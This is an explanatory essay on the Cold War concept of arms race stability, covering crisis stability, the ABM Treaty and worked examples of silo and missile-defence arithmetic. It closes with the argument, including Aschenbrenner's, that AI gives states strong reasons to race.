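# Arms race stability: the Cold War concept and what it says about competition in AI

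## What arms race stability means and how it differs from crisis stability

Arms race stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive to enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. American strategists developed the idea during the Cold War alongside crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. A rivalry can have one without the other. For example, two states may protect their forces so well that neither would think of attacking, yet still spend heavily every year because each fears falling behind. Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means having both. Analysts still judge nuclear weapons and treaties by whether they strengthen or weaken strategic stability, and the historian Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that they increasingly apply the same test to newer military technologies, including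 artificial intelligence (AI).

### The problem around 1960

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each do the other enormous damage, and each worried that the other might do it without warning. An American government panel, the Gaither committee, reported on the threat of a Soviet nuclear attack in 1957. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva the following year to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. Thomas Schelling, an economist who taught at Harvard, later recalled both when he explained where his idea of stability came from. (Historians still argue, according to Gavin, over whether Schelling, Bernard Brodie or Albert Wohlstetter got there first.)

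In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) argued that enemies who can destroy each other have a common interest in how each builds its forces. An advantage in striking first makes war more likely, so each side may benefit from giving up some of its capacity for surprise attack if the other does the same. Both also lose from false alarms and panics, from being dragged into a war by a third country, and from spending money on programmes that cancel each other out. This common interest does not depend on trust, and Schelling thought the two sides would reach an understanding more easily if they openly admitted their distrust.

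The argument broke with the older tradition of disarmament, whose supporters wanted fewer weapons and eventually none. Schelling cared about what the weapons could do. A force that can survive an attack and then destroy cities, but cannot destroy the enemy's missiles, gives neither side a reason to strike first, however brutal its purpose. He compared a standoff between two such forces to an exchange of hostages. Such a standoff requires what strategists call a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Schelling warned that this kind of arms control could raise military spending and might mean negotiating for more weapons, or for different ones.

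### Crisis stability

Schelling worried most about what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The political scientist Jervis revisited the argument in 1991 in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. Two states may both prefer peace but have weapons that would do far better in a first strike than after receiving one. If one of them comes to think war is likely during a crisis, it expects to be attacked unless it attacks first, so it readies its forces. The other sees the preparations, draws the same conclusion and readies its own forces, and war can follow although neither wanted it.

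Simple algebra shows when a state would strike first. Let P be the value to the state of continued peace, F the value of a war in which it strikes first, and S the value of a war in which its rival strikes first. P is the highest and S the lowest. If the state puts the chance of an imminent attack at q, waiting is worth qS + (1 − q)P. Striking first is worth F, so it is the better choice when q exceeds (P − F)/(P − S). With invented values of 0 for P, −60 for F and −100 for S, the state attacks if it puts the chance of an imminent attack above 60 percent. If both sides move their missiles into submarines, striking first hardly helps, so F might fall to −95, which would raise the threshold to 95 percent.

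Arms controllers concentrated on the gap between F and S, which policy could change. Jervis complained that they neglected P. With the original weapons, a state that expects a bleak future even if peace holds (say P at −30) will strike at a probability of only about 43 percent.

### The incentive to build up

Arms race stability concerns decisions that take years, and Schelling's account of it depends largely on information. He was not much troubled by what the arms race cost in 1960, but he could imagine it accelerating, because a government that cannot count its rival's missiles has to assume a number. The "missile gap" that American officials felt obliged to assume might be larger than the real one. They would then build weapons to close the gap they had assumed, and the Soviet Union would have to respond to those weapons.

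He illustrated the point with a simplified case in which each side feels reasonably safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest level if each knows how many missiles the other really has, but otherwise each may feel driven to build without limit.

Whether a build-up continues depends on how much each side overestimates the other, as some arithmetic (not Schelling's) shows. Say each side has 100 missiles and can tolerate being outnumbered two to one. If each plans against a worst-case estimate of four times the true figure, it sees a possible 400 on the other side and wants 200. Once both have 200, each sees a possible 800 and wants 400, and so on. If the worst-case estimate is only one and a half times the true figure, each sees a possible 150 and needs 75, so it stays at 100. The build-up continues without end only when the ratio of the estimate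 to the true figure is larger than the ratio by which each side can tolerate being outnumbered.

Better information can also put a country at a disadvantage. Inspectors who count its missiles may learn where they are, and a government that discloses its weakness can no longer bluff. In 1960 the United States knew less about Soviet forces than the Soviet Union knew about American ones. Schelling suggested that Soviet leaders might nonetheless prefer Washington to know the truth, since matching an American crash programme against an imaginary Soviet force would cost the Soviet Union money.

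Measures that calm a crisis can also look like arms racing. Schelling gave the example of a government that puts more of its effort into ballistic-missile submarines because they can survive an attack. A rival that doesn't understand this motive may see only a more threatening force, which gives it a reason to build more weapons of its own. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe.

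Deep disarmament carries a different risk. When both sides have very few weapons, a small secret addition gives a large advantage, and Schelling thought that arms races might be more violent the lower the level from which they started. Arms controllers use the term "breakout" for a sudden build-up meant to gain a large advantage before the rival can respond. Arms race stability depends on whether either side has reason to add more weapons, so the level of arms alone does not show whether it exists.

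### Warner's three senses and Acton's narrower one

Officials and scholars have since used "strategic stability" for many things. The nuclear policy analyst Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, takes his starting point from Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the talks on the New START arms treaty. Warner had noticed three senses in circulation:

- Most narrowly, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first and no incentive to build up their nuclear forces.
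- More broadly, nuclear-armed states are not fighting one another.
- Most broadly, states in a region or in the world at large enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations.

Acton considers even the narrowest of these definitions too broad. If a state losing a conventional war fires a nuclear weapon to make its enemy halt, Warner's narrow sense would class the incentive to do so as crisis instability. Acton would not, because the state did not act from fear that its enemy was about to use nuclear weapons. He similarly defines arms race stability as the absence of incentives, real or perceived, to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that in a crisis the opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first. A state that builds missiles for prestige, or to satisfy its own military bureaucracy, may be racing, but its build-up is not evidence of arms race instability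 in Acton's sense.

Acton distinguishes the two dangers because they need different remedies. Fear of a first strike calls for survivable forces, hardened command systems and better warning, while a weak state's fear of conventional defeat calls for steps such as a more even conventional balance. Measures against one danger may aggravate the other, and he thinks that a single word for both would hide this trade-off.

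He also argues that crisis instability and arms race instability are the same phenomenon on different timescales. A state that doubts whether its nuclear force would survive an attack can fire first within minutes or days, or raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days. The Chinese defence minister Lin Biao raised the alert level in October 1969, when he feared an imminent Soviet attack at the height of a border crisis. Over months, the state can move weapons it already has, and over years it can build more.

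Acton's main example is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962. Until then Khrushchev had accepted a limited force of long-range nuclear weapons, well behind the American one. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer, at the height of the Berlin crisis. The news appears to have helped push him into sending existing SS-4 and SS-5 missiles to Cuba, which he could do within months. Worry about the survival of his forces also appears to have been important in his decision that year to authorise a major build-up of long-range weapons. The same fear thus seems to have contributed to both the deployment that set off the Cuban missile crisis and a long expansion of the Soviet arsenal. Jervis had earlier made a related point, describing crisis instability as an extreme and fast-acting case of the security dilemma.

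David Yost, a critic of the concept, pointed out that the Soviet Union kept building up its nuclear forces through the 1970s, long after it could be sure of retaliating, though some American analysts had expected it to stop. Acton replies that a secure second-strike capability was necessary for the build-up to end but not sufficient, since states arm for many reasons. He proposes testing instead whether states start to build when they fear for the survival of their forces, as the Soviet Union did.

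That test is easier to pass. Passing it shows that the fear can start a build-up, but not how much of any given build-up the fear explains. Both sides also had other motives. Gavin stresses the American promise to defend Western Europe against stronger conventional forces, which gave Washington reasons to want a nuclear edge whether or not its own missiles were safe. A state may also build up because it hopes to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose terms on rivals who cannot recover. Acton's definition excludes such motives, while the wider definition, any incentive to build up in response to a rival, includes them and is more useful for technologies where the fear is not of a nuclear first strike.

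### The idea as official policy

By the end of the Cold War, both superpowers had agreed in writing to pursue crisis stability, described in almost the same terms as in 1960. In a joint statement of 1 June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union set out their aims for the arms talks that would follow START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that they were about to finish (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). They would try to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, give priority to forces that could survive one, and reduce the number of warheads on each missile or bomber.

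The statement addresses arms races under the name of predictability, without using the words "arms race". The two governments agreed that while START lasted, they would tell each other at the beginning of each year how they planned to change the numbers of their strategic offensive arms by the end of that year. Thirty years earlier, Schelling had suggested exchanging information so that neither side would build against an imaginary force. The governments also promised "effective verification" by remote observation, cooperative measures and inspectors on the ground, so that each side could check that the other was keeping the agreement rather than rely on its word alone.

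The United States and the Soviet Union affirmed that strengthening strategic stability served the interests of both in June 1979, in the *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* (reproduced by CVCE). McDowell is therefore mistaken to call the 1990 statement their first agreed use of "strategic stability" in *Stability by Any Other Name*, a comparison of Russian and American doctrine. The 1990 statement is more useful as evidence because the negotiators spelled out what they would do to achieve stability. It does not prove that the governments shared one theory because, as Acton concedes, the Soviet Union may have signed such agreements for reasons of its own.

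### Russian and Chinese usage

Russian officials now use "strategic stability" to mean far more than incentives to strike first or build more weapons. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, has said that Russia will not agree to further nuclear cuts until negotiators address every factor that affects strategic stability. Some of the factors he lists, such as missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, fit the narrow sense well enough, because they might threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Others, such as the imbalance in conventional armies, fit only a broader sense.

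McDowell finds the same range of meanings in official documents from 2010 to 2020. Russia's 2010 military doctrine listed attempts to destabilise individual states and attempts to undermine strategic stability under a single item in its list of dangers. He tentatively reads this as a reference to the uprisings that had brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. In 2016 the Russian and Chinese presidents jointly declared that treating strategic stability as a purely military, nuclear concept was too narrow, and they added political conditions such as non-interference in other countries' affairs. McDowell concludes that talks on all these factors would require the United States to reverse several major policies. The breadth of the term makes it harder to agree on limits to particular weapons, the one thing that would weaken the incentive to build them.

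According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (2018), Chinese strategists traditionally used "strategic stability" to mean the overall military, political, diplomatic and economic health of a relationship between two states, but they increasingly use it to mean a nuclear relationship in which each side is vulnerable to the other. Both meanings are still in use. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese technical expert describes a "holistic" school, influential among academics and diplomats, and a smaller "reductionist" school of technical and military specialists, including the expert, who use the term to mean weak incentives for nuclear attack and for arms racing. The holistic view affects diplomacy. Zhao (2024), a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, reports that Chinese officials are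 saying increasingly clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues.

Some Chinese writers doubt that the concept fits their case. Acton cites a literature that treats balance and symmetry as part of its meaning, so that one cannot apply it directly to a relationship as unequal as that between China and the United States. According to the Asan Institute's *Defining Strategic Stability*, Chinese experts raised the same objection after the American nuclear policy review of 2010, because the term suggests two roughly equal nuclear powers and the arsenals were far from equal.

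The expert who writes for Brookings argues instead that stability between unequal arsenals is possible if the United States accepts China's ability to retaliate as a fact and stops trying to weaken it. Because Washington has reached no such consensus, the expert argues, China has reason to strengthen its force, and a larger Chinese arsenal restores stability. Many American experts see the same growth as a threat because, the expert suggests, they are used to superiority. This is one side's account of its own build-up, and in 2013 Acton thought there was too little evidence to separate Beijing's strategic motives from its bureaucratic ones.

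The reasoning is still sound. By definition, arms race stability requires the weaker side to be confident that it could retaliate, but it doesn't require equal forces. Until the weaker side has that confidence, it has an incentive to build up its forces, and the stronger side may then respond.

Schelling's remedy also works less well when rivals' arsenals are unequal. For many years China kept its small arsenal safe partly by refusing to say how large it was, so that no attacker could be confident of destroying all of it. The openness that would calm an arms race could make such a state's forces more vulnerable in a crisis.

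### Race, incentive and war

People arguing about arms races often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether a race is under way, whether the rivals have an incentive to race, and whether racing would lead to war.

Two states may both be arming without reacting to each other. Gavin cites a history of the Soviet-American competition based on documents that are still classified. He reports that its authors largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for either side's decisions about its forces. A state can also have an incentive to arm before it acts on that incentive. According to Acton, Khrushchev's long-range force was already inferior before 1962, but he was content with it until news of the American plan alarmed him.

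Britain and France ran the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century without ever coming close to war. Gavin, who offers the example, says scholars have reached no consensus on whether arms races cause wars, though many see such races as a response to political conflict. Jervis likewise held that wars come mainly from clashes of political interest, and he found it hard to name a single inadvertent one. This is a serious criticism of strategists who expected technical arms control to bring peace. It is a much weaker criticism of arms race stability, which concerns the incentive to build weapons. Rivals who never fight can still waste money, rush weapons into service, or make each other more afraid.

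Writers who ask whether AI creates an incentive of this kind use some further terms:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, although authors draw the line in different places.
- Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
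- Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others by publication, imitation, theft or independent discovery.
- Compute is the computing hardware, and the amount of calculation, that developers use to train and run AI.
- An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run.

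## What made nuclear competition more or less stable

Whether a state gains by adding weapons depends largely on the kinds of weapons it and its rival have. By the late 1960s American arms controllers regarded missile defences and accurate land-based missiles as dangerous, and missile-carrying submarines as safe. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show why. Their force sizes, probabilities and costs are invented unless a source is named.

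### Silos and multiple warheads

In a simple example, two states have 1,000 missiles each. Every missile sits in its own underground silo and carries one warhead. A warhead aimed at a silo has a 0.8 chance of destroying it, so an attacker destroys an average of 0.8 silos for each missile it fires. If it fires all 1,000, it destroys about 800 missiles and has none left, while the other state still has about 200.

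Suppose each missile instead carries ten warheads that can go to different silos. These are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. One missile now destroys eight silos on average, and the attacker can target all 1,000 silos with only 100 missiles. With 200 missiles, it can send two warheads to each silo. A silo then survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 4 percent of the time.

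| Attack on 1,000 silos | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One warhead per missile | 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 200 |
| Ten per missile, one aimed at each silo | 100 | 800 | 900 | 200 |
| Ten per missile, two aimed at each silo | 200 | 960 | 800 | 40 |

The same arithmetic affects the incentive to build. Suppose a state wants 1,000 of its missiles to survive an attack, and its rival adds 100 missiles. If each new missile carries one warhead, the 100 can destroy 80 silos, so the state needs 80 more missiles. If each carries ten, they can destroy 800, so it needs 800 more. The rival then has to respond. With single warheads, the additions shrink at each step, from 100 to 80 to 64 to 51, and the build-up dies away. With ten warheads, they grow from 100 to 800 to 6,400. No government could keep that up for long, so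 it would have to find another way to protect its missiles.

A count of surviving missiles can mislead, though. The victim's last 200 missiles could still destroy its attacker's cities, so a lead of 900 to 200 may be worth nothing. Jervis argued in 1991 that neither side has much reason to strike first as long as both expect an all-out war to devastate them. They have more reason to if leaders care about who has more warheads left, because missiles with multiple warheads and vulnerable command systems then favour the attacker. The incentive to build more missiles also depends on what leaders think the extra ones are for.

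### Missile defence

Even defences against missiles can threaten a state that relies on retaliation. In the single-warhead case, 200 of the state's 1,000 missiles survive an attack. Suppose the state regards 200 as just enough to deter its rival, which then installs 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead. The interceptors would stop only a tenth of a first strike by all 1,000 missiles, but half of a retaliatory strike by the 200 survivors.

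To land 200 warheads again, the state needs 300 to survive. Only one silo in five survives, so it must build 500 more missiles if the rival can aim a warhead at each new silo. If it can put the new missiles where the rival cannot find them, it needs only 100. The state therefore needs between one and five new warheads to offset each effective interceptor.

Nobody can be sure before a war how many of a rival's interceptors will work, so a cautious planner assumes that they all will. A state that could get 200 warheads through before the rival built its defence might add 100 hidden warheads in response. If only 30 interceptors then work, 270 warheads get through, and the rival has paid for a defence that leaves it worse off.

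Relative cost decides whether such a contest is worth starting. If an interceptor costs twice as much as the warhead that offsets it, the defender spends two dollars to make its rival spend one. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, declined to build a thick missile defence of American cities because the Soviet offensive force was already large and could grow further. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, cites this decision as evidence against a mechanical arms race, since the United States foresaw a major Soviet build-up and chose not to answer it. The decision is also a good example of how arms race stability can work, because McNamara saw nothing to gain by building.

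### Submarines, and a case where the two kinds of stability conflict

If a state puts 300 of its 1,000 missiles on submarines at sea that its rival cannot find, those 300 will survive a first strike no matter how many warheads the rival adds. The rival therefore has less reason to strike first or to build more missiles for attacking silos.

Early submarine missiles were also too inaccurate to threaten silos. According to Wohlstetter, the initial design of Polaris, the first American missile of this kind, implied that half the shots would fall outside an area of 50 square miles. A state could therefore add submarines without endangering its rival's ability to retaliate. This advantage depended on the missiles being inaccurate, and accuracy was already improving. By 1974 Wohlstetter put the equivalent area for strategic rockets at tenths of a square mile, and he expected it to shrink to hundredths.

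Protecting missiles on land could improve crisis stability but encourage an arms race. President Carter's administration planned to hide 200 new MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters. An attacker that did not know which shelters held missiles would have to hit them all. If it aimed one warhead at each shelter, with a kill probability of 0.8, it would use 4,600 warheads to destroy about 160 missiles carrying 1,600 warheads. The plan should have improved crisis stability because an attacker would use far more warheads than it destroyed. But it also gave the Soviet Union a reason to build thousands more warheads, and the United States might have responded with more shelters.

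The strategist Colin Gray reports in *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982) that the Central Intelligence Agency's highest estimate of the Soviet response was allegedly well over 20,000 warheads. Gray was sceptical because the agency had relied largely on strategic logic rather than on evidence from the Soviet Union. The United States never built the shelters, so the prediction was never tested.

### Offence, defence and the cost of falling behind

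In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave a more general account of when one state's safety endangers another's. He thought it depended on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

Jervis divided the first variable into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it must spend less than a dollar, each reaction is smaller than the action that prompted it and the build-up settles down, as with the single-warhead missiles above. The second is whether states do better to attack or to wait, given the forces they already have. He thought the first question mattered most for arms races and the second mattered most in a crisis.

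The second variable matters because a state that can buy recognisably defensive weapons can protect itself without making others less safe. Nuclear weapons made the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons confusing. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains that strategists came to treat forces for destroying an enemy's country as defensive, because they deterred attack, and missile defences as offensive, because a state with good defences might attack and escape retaliation. Critics doubt that anyone can sort weapons in this way. Missile interceptors, for example, protect a state's ability to retaliate if they are placed around its silos but threaten its rival's if they are placed around its cities, and one system may do some of both.

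Jervis also asked how badly a state would suffer if its rival armed and it did not. A state that could survive falling behind can wait to see what its rival does and need not match every build-up. When Americans debated a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, they faced the same rival and the same technology but disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

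Fear of coming second can also stop officials from considering restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built. He favoured building, because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which would have saved both countries the money.

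### When does a build-up stop?

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, worked out where a build-up would end if states could attack as well as arm. In his simplest model, two identical states each decide in every period whether to build one unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate across periods. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, where *m* is greater than 1. A high *m* means defence has a large advantage.

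Suppose each state has *a* units. If one builds while the other does not, it has *a* + 1 units against *a*. This is too few to win if (*a* + 1)/*a* is less than *m*, which is the same as saying that *a* is greater than 1/(*m* − 1). If the states are patient enough and care enough about conquest relative to the cost of arms, they build up to the first whole number that meets this condition, and then they stop:

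| Ratio needed to win (*m*) | Units at which both states stop | Lead from building once more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.33 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.09 to 1 |

As *m* gets closer to 1, the stopping point rises without limit. If *m* equals 1, both states build forever.

A unit in this model is the amount a state can build before its rival sees it and responds, so better monitoring lowers the level at which both can stop. If *m* is 1.5 and a state can add 100 missiles before its rival responds, each needs 300 to be safe from a breakout. If better surveillance reduces that 100 to 20, each needs only 60.

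Fearon also studied a version in which extra arms gradually raise the chance of victory. States then stop at a higher level of arms if they want territory more, if war costs less, if offence has a greater advantage or if monitoring is worse. When the build-up would cost too much, they fight at the start instead. The model assumes that weapons never become obsolete and that each state knows what the other wants, which real governments often do not.

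Schelling warned that secret additions matter more when both sides have few weapons, and the same reasoning shows that he was right. A state that hides 100 extra missiles gains a 10 percent lead if each side has 1,000, but a 100 percent lead if each has 100. With *m* at 1.5, an agreement at 1,000 missiles could withstand 499 hidden ones, while an agreement at 100 could withstand only 49.

Low levels may also require closer inspection. Wohlstetter mentions Jerome Wiesner's suggestion that inspection might have to double if forces were halved. However, a complete ban can be easier to check than a low limit, even though undetected cheating would matter most under a ban. American officials who wanted to ban missile defences completely argued that this would also rule out testing, which would make secret violations almost impossible.

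Limits on numbers leave states free to improve their weapons. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, considered a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Both sides might still make their existing weapons more accurate and reliable, and some argued that the United States would gain more from this. Rothenberg thought cuts would do more for stability if they removed vulnerable weapons, but that unrestricted research could undo the benefit.

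### Races in numbers and races in quality

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, had already argued that in a race in numbers, the state with more resources and determination eventually pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead. In a race in quality, he argued, each new weapon makes the old ones less useful, so the rivals start again from nearly equal positions.

The British and French navies showed how quickly a lead could disappear. In 1852 Britain had 73 sailing battleships and France had 45. France concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each navy had 29 steam battleships. France then moved first to iron-armoured ships. In May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction, while Britain had seven. Britain had more industry, however, and by 1866 it led again, 19 to 13.

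A weaker state has a strong incentive to innovate. A stronger state would rather keep the weapons in which it leads, but it may have to innovate first because its rival will do so anyway. Britain faced this choice in 1904, when Admiral Sir John Fisher proposed the Dreadnought, a battleship that would make existing ones obsolete. By one estimate, Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Huntington still thought Fisher was right, because other navies were about to build similar ships. Germany's fleet of the new ships never exceeded 64 percent of Britain's in the years that followed.

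Moving first can also backfire. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors argued that the United States had made a mistake by moving first with multiple warheads in 1970. The Soviet Union copied them, and the Soviet versions made American land-based missiles vulnerable.

Huntington thought races to build better weapons were less likely to lead to war than races to build more of them, since they keep rivals roughly equal and do not require ever more money and men. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while armoured ships were replacing wooden ones. He also saw almost no support in recent experience for the fear of a decisive technical breakthrough. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and a hydrogen bomb only ten months after it. Rivals tended to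 make the same discoveries at about the same time, and a state needed years to turn a design into a large force. The argument is weaker for a weapon that its inventor could use on a large scale almost immediately.

Huntington's safer kind of race is still unstable in the sense that matters here, because each innovation gives both sides a new reason to build, so arms races are "always beginning, never ending". Fearon's states can stop because the weapons they have built keep their value, but if a new weapon made the old ones useless, they would have to start building again.

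### The ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 applied these ideas to missile defences, the weapons that worried arms controllers most. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence bases each, which they later reduced to one. Its supporters expected it to prevent a costly race in defences and remove one reason for building more offensive warheads.

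President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara first proposed talks on these defences in the mid-1960s. Johnson wanted to avoid the cost of a race, and McNamara hoped to convince Soviet leaders that further racing was futile. The next administration's aims were more mixed. Richard Nixon had promised voters in 1968 to restore American superiority. *The Purposes of Arms Control* quotes a May 1969 memorandum in which Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

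Melvin Laird and David Packard, two officials at the Defense Department, believed that American electronics and manufacturing would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The Senate approved the first phase that August only after the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they began to support strict limits that would at least hold the Soviet Union to the same low level.

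They changed their minds when Congress seemed willing to fund more sites to protect missile silos. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. It later proposed several interceptors beside every American silo, while the Soviet Union would keep only its base near Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits. But the final treaty allowed research into new kinds of defence and some testing, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Laird and Packard preferred a treaty that was harder to verify over one that would have ended American testing.

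Soviet leaders may also have been seeking an advantage. Gray argues that the treaty helped them by ending a competition in which they were almost ten years behind. The fact that both governments signed is therefore poor evidence that either had accepted the theory of stability, but it does show that governments can agree to limit a weapon for different reasons.

The treaty's results also support the theory only in part. It prevented a large build-up of the defences it covered. But according to Gray, the Soviet Union still deployed offensive forces well suited to defeating Safeguard, even though the treaty had stopped Safeguard from going ahead. He concludes that Soviet planners wanted to be able to destroy American missiles in any case. Supporters could reply that the Soviet Union might have built even more warheads if the United States had built a dozen defensive sites, though nobody can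 know. The treaty removed one incentive to build warheads, but others remained.

### Was there a race at all?

Wohlstetter went further and denied that the United States had been racing. Schelling had feared that American planners were building against an exaggerated Soviet force. To test this, Wohlstetter examined 51 predictions of Soviet deployments that two defence secretaries had presented to Congress. The Soviet Union eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the top of it in 42. Rothenberg had also underestimated the Soviet Union in 1967, when he judged that it had probably given up trying to compete in numbers.

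The American budget for strategic forces fell rather than spiralling upwards, from more than $19 billion in its peak years, between 1956 and 1961, to $6.77 billion in 1974 (both in 1974 dollars). The number of offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–1960 and 1972, but their average explosive power fell by more than three quarters.

These figures are strong evidence against a spiral sustained by American overestimates. They are weaker evidence against arms race instability in general, because they cover only American spending and the Soviet Union was building quickly. Wohlstetter himself suggested that the Soviet Union may have overtaken the United States in missiles partly because it did not expect the Americans to respond. If so, American restraint increased the Soviet incentive to build.

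Gray thought "arms race" was mainly a metaphor. A major weapon took about ten years to develop, so neither side could respond quickly to the other's latest programme. The Soviet Union planned its economy in five-year cycles and tried to keep its weapons factories busy. Its military spending grew by roughly 4 percent a year under Leonid Brezhnev. American decisions also had domestic causes. For example, the number of MX missiles, 200, was a compromise between the Air Force and a senator.

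Gray's case also has problems. He admits that there was almost no direct evidence of why the Soviet Union built particular weapons, so he had to infer its motives from the weapons themselves, as his opponents did. He also says in one place that Soviet planners paid attention to the overall level of American effort, and in another that Soviet effort was largely independent of changes in American effort.

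Later evidence supports his main point. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) cites a classified 1973 RAND Corporation study and a 1981 Defense Department history, which both found that the superpowers reacted to each other slowly and selectively. In interviews after the Cold War, Soviet officials blamed the build-up mainly on a powerful commission that wanted steady work for the arms industry. The paper argues that China's recent expansion has internal causes too, because China kept a small force for decades and began to expand only after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80 percent. That timing counts against a simple reaction to American numbers, but it doesn't rule out a reaction to American missile defences or accurate conventional weapons, which could threaten a small Chinese force even as the American stockpile shrank.

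Jervis and Acton answered different parts of this criticism. Gray had argued in 1980 that the United States could not let Soviet forces become completely secure, because it had to be able to threaten a nuclear strike on behalf of its allies. This need would give it a permanent reason to build weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles. Jervis replied that a limited war could escalate even if neither government wanted it to. During the Cuban missile crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. The risk of unintended escalation deters attacks on allies whether or not the attacker's missiles are vulnerable, so the United States could protect Europe without being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Jervis conceded that this would not reassure leaders who believed they needed superiority at every level of warfare.

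Acton responded by limiting the claim to build-ups that come from fear of a nuclear first strike. With this limit, most of Gray's examples no longer count against the concept, but the concept also explains fewer weapons.

The critics are largely right that neither superpower matched the other weapon for weapon, but they have not shown that incentives were unimportant. Gray himself explains that the ABM Treaty suited the Soviet Union because it was losing an expensive competition and had good reason to end it.

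### Build-ups and war

Counting past cases has not settled whether arms races cause war. In 1982 Gray could say only that they had preceded some wars and not others. Huntington listed 13 races since 1840. According to the editors who reprinted his essay, the five that ended in war lasted about five years on average, the three that ended in arms control about ten, and those that petered out about twenty. Huntington thought the danger was greatest near the beginning, before the two sides got used to each other's increases. But Fearon's model tentatively suggests that races between unequal rivals become more dangerous as they go on.

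The list cannot settle whether the length of a race affects the danger of war. Four of the five races that ended in war were part of the lead-up to the Second World War, so they are hardly separate cases. War also cuts a race short, so the races that ended in war would look brief even if length did not affect the danger.

### Conditions that weaken the incentive to build

The arguments and cases above suggest that rivals have less incentive to build up when:

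- Extra capability stops paying. A state that can already retaliate from submarines gains little from more missiles, unless it hopes to disarm its rival.
- A breakout gains little. This depends on how much a state can add before its rival responds, and on how large a lead it needs to win.
- Offsetting a rival's new weapons costs less than the weapons themselves.
- Each side can see what the other has and what it is building.
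- A state that falls behind has time to respond before its rival can use the lead.

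## The case that AI gives states strong reasons to race

Writers who expect an AI race doubt that the conditions which weaken the incentive to build more nuclear weapons hold for AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
2. The country in front therefore pulls further ahead.
3. It can turn its lead into military or economic dominance.
4. The country behind cannot recover.
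5. Both governments know this.

If all five are true, a government has a reason to build up even if it would prefer not to compete, because hesitating could mean losing for good. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that stability depends on what leaders think the technology can do. Even if the rest of the argument is wrong, their belief might lead two governments to race for an advantage that does not exist.

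### From faster research to lasting dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential version of the argument in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, doing a century of military research in less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thinks the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of a few months might be if AI improved fast enough.

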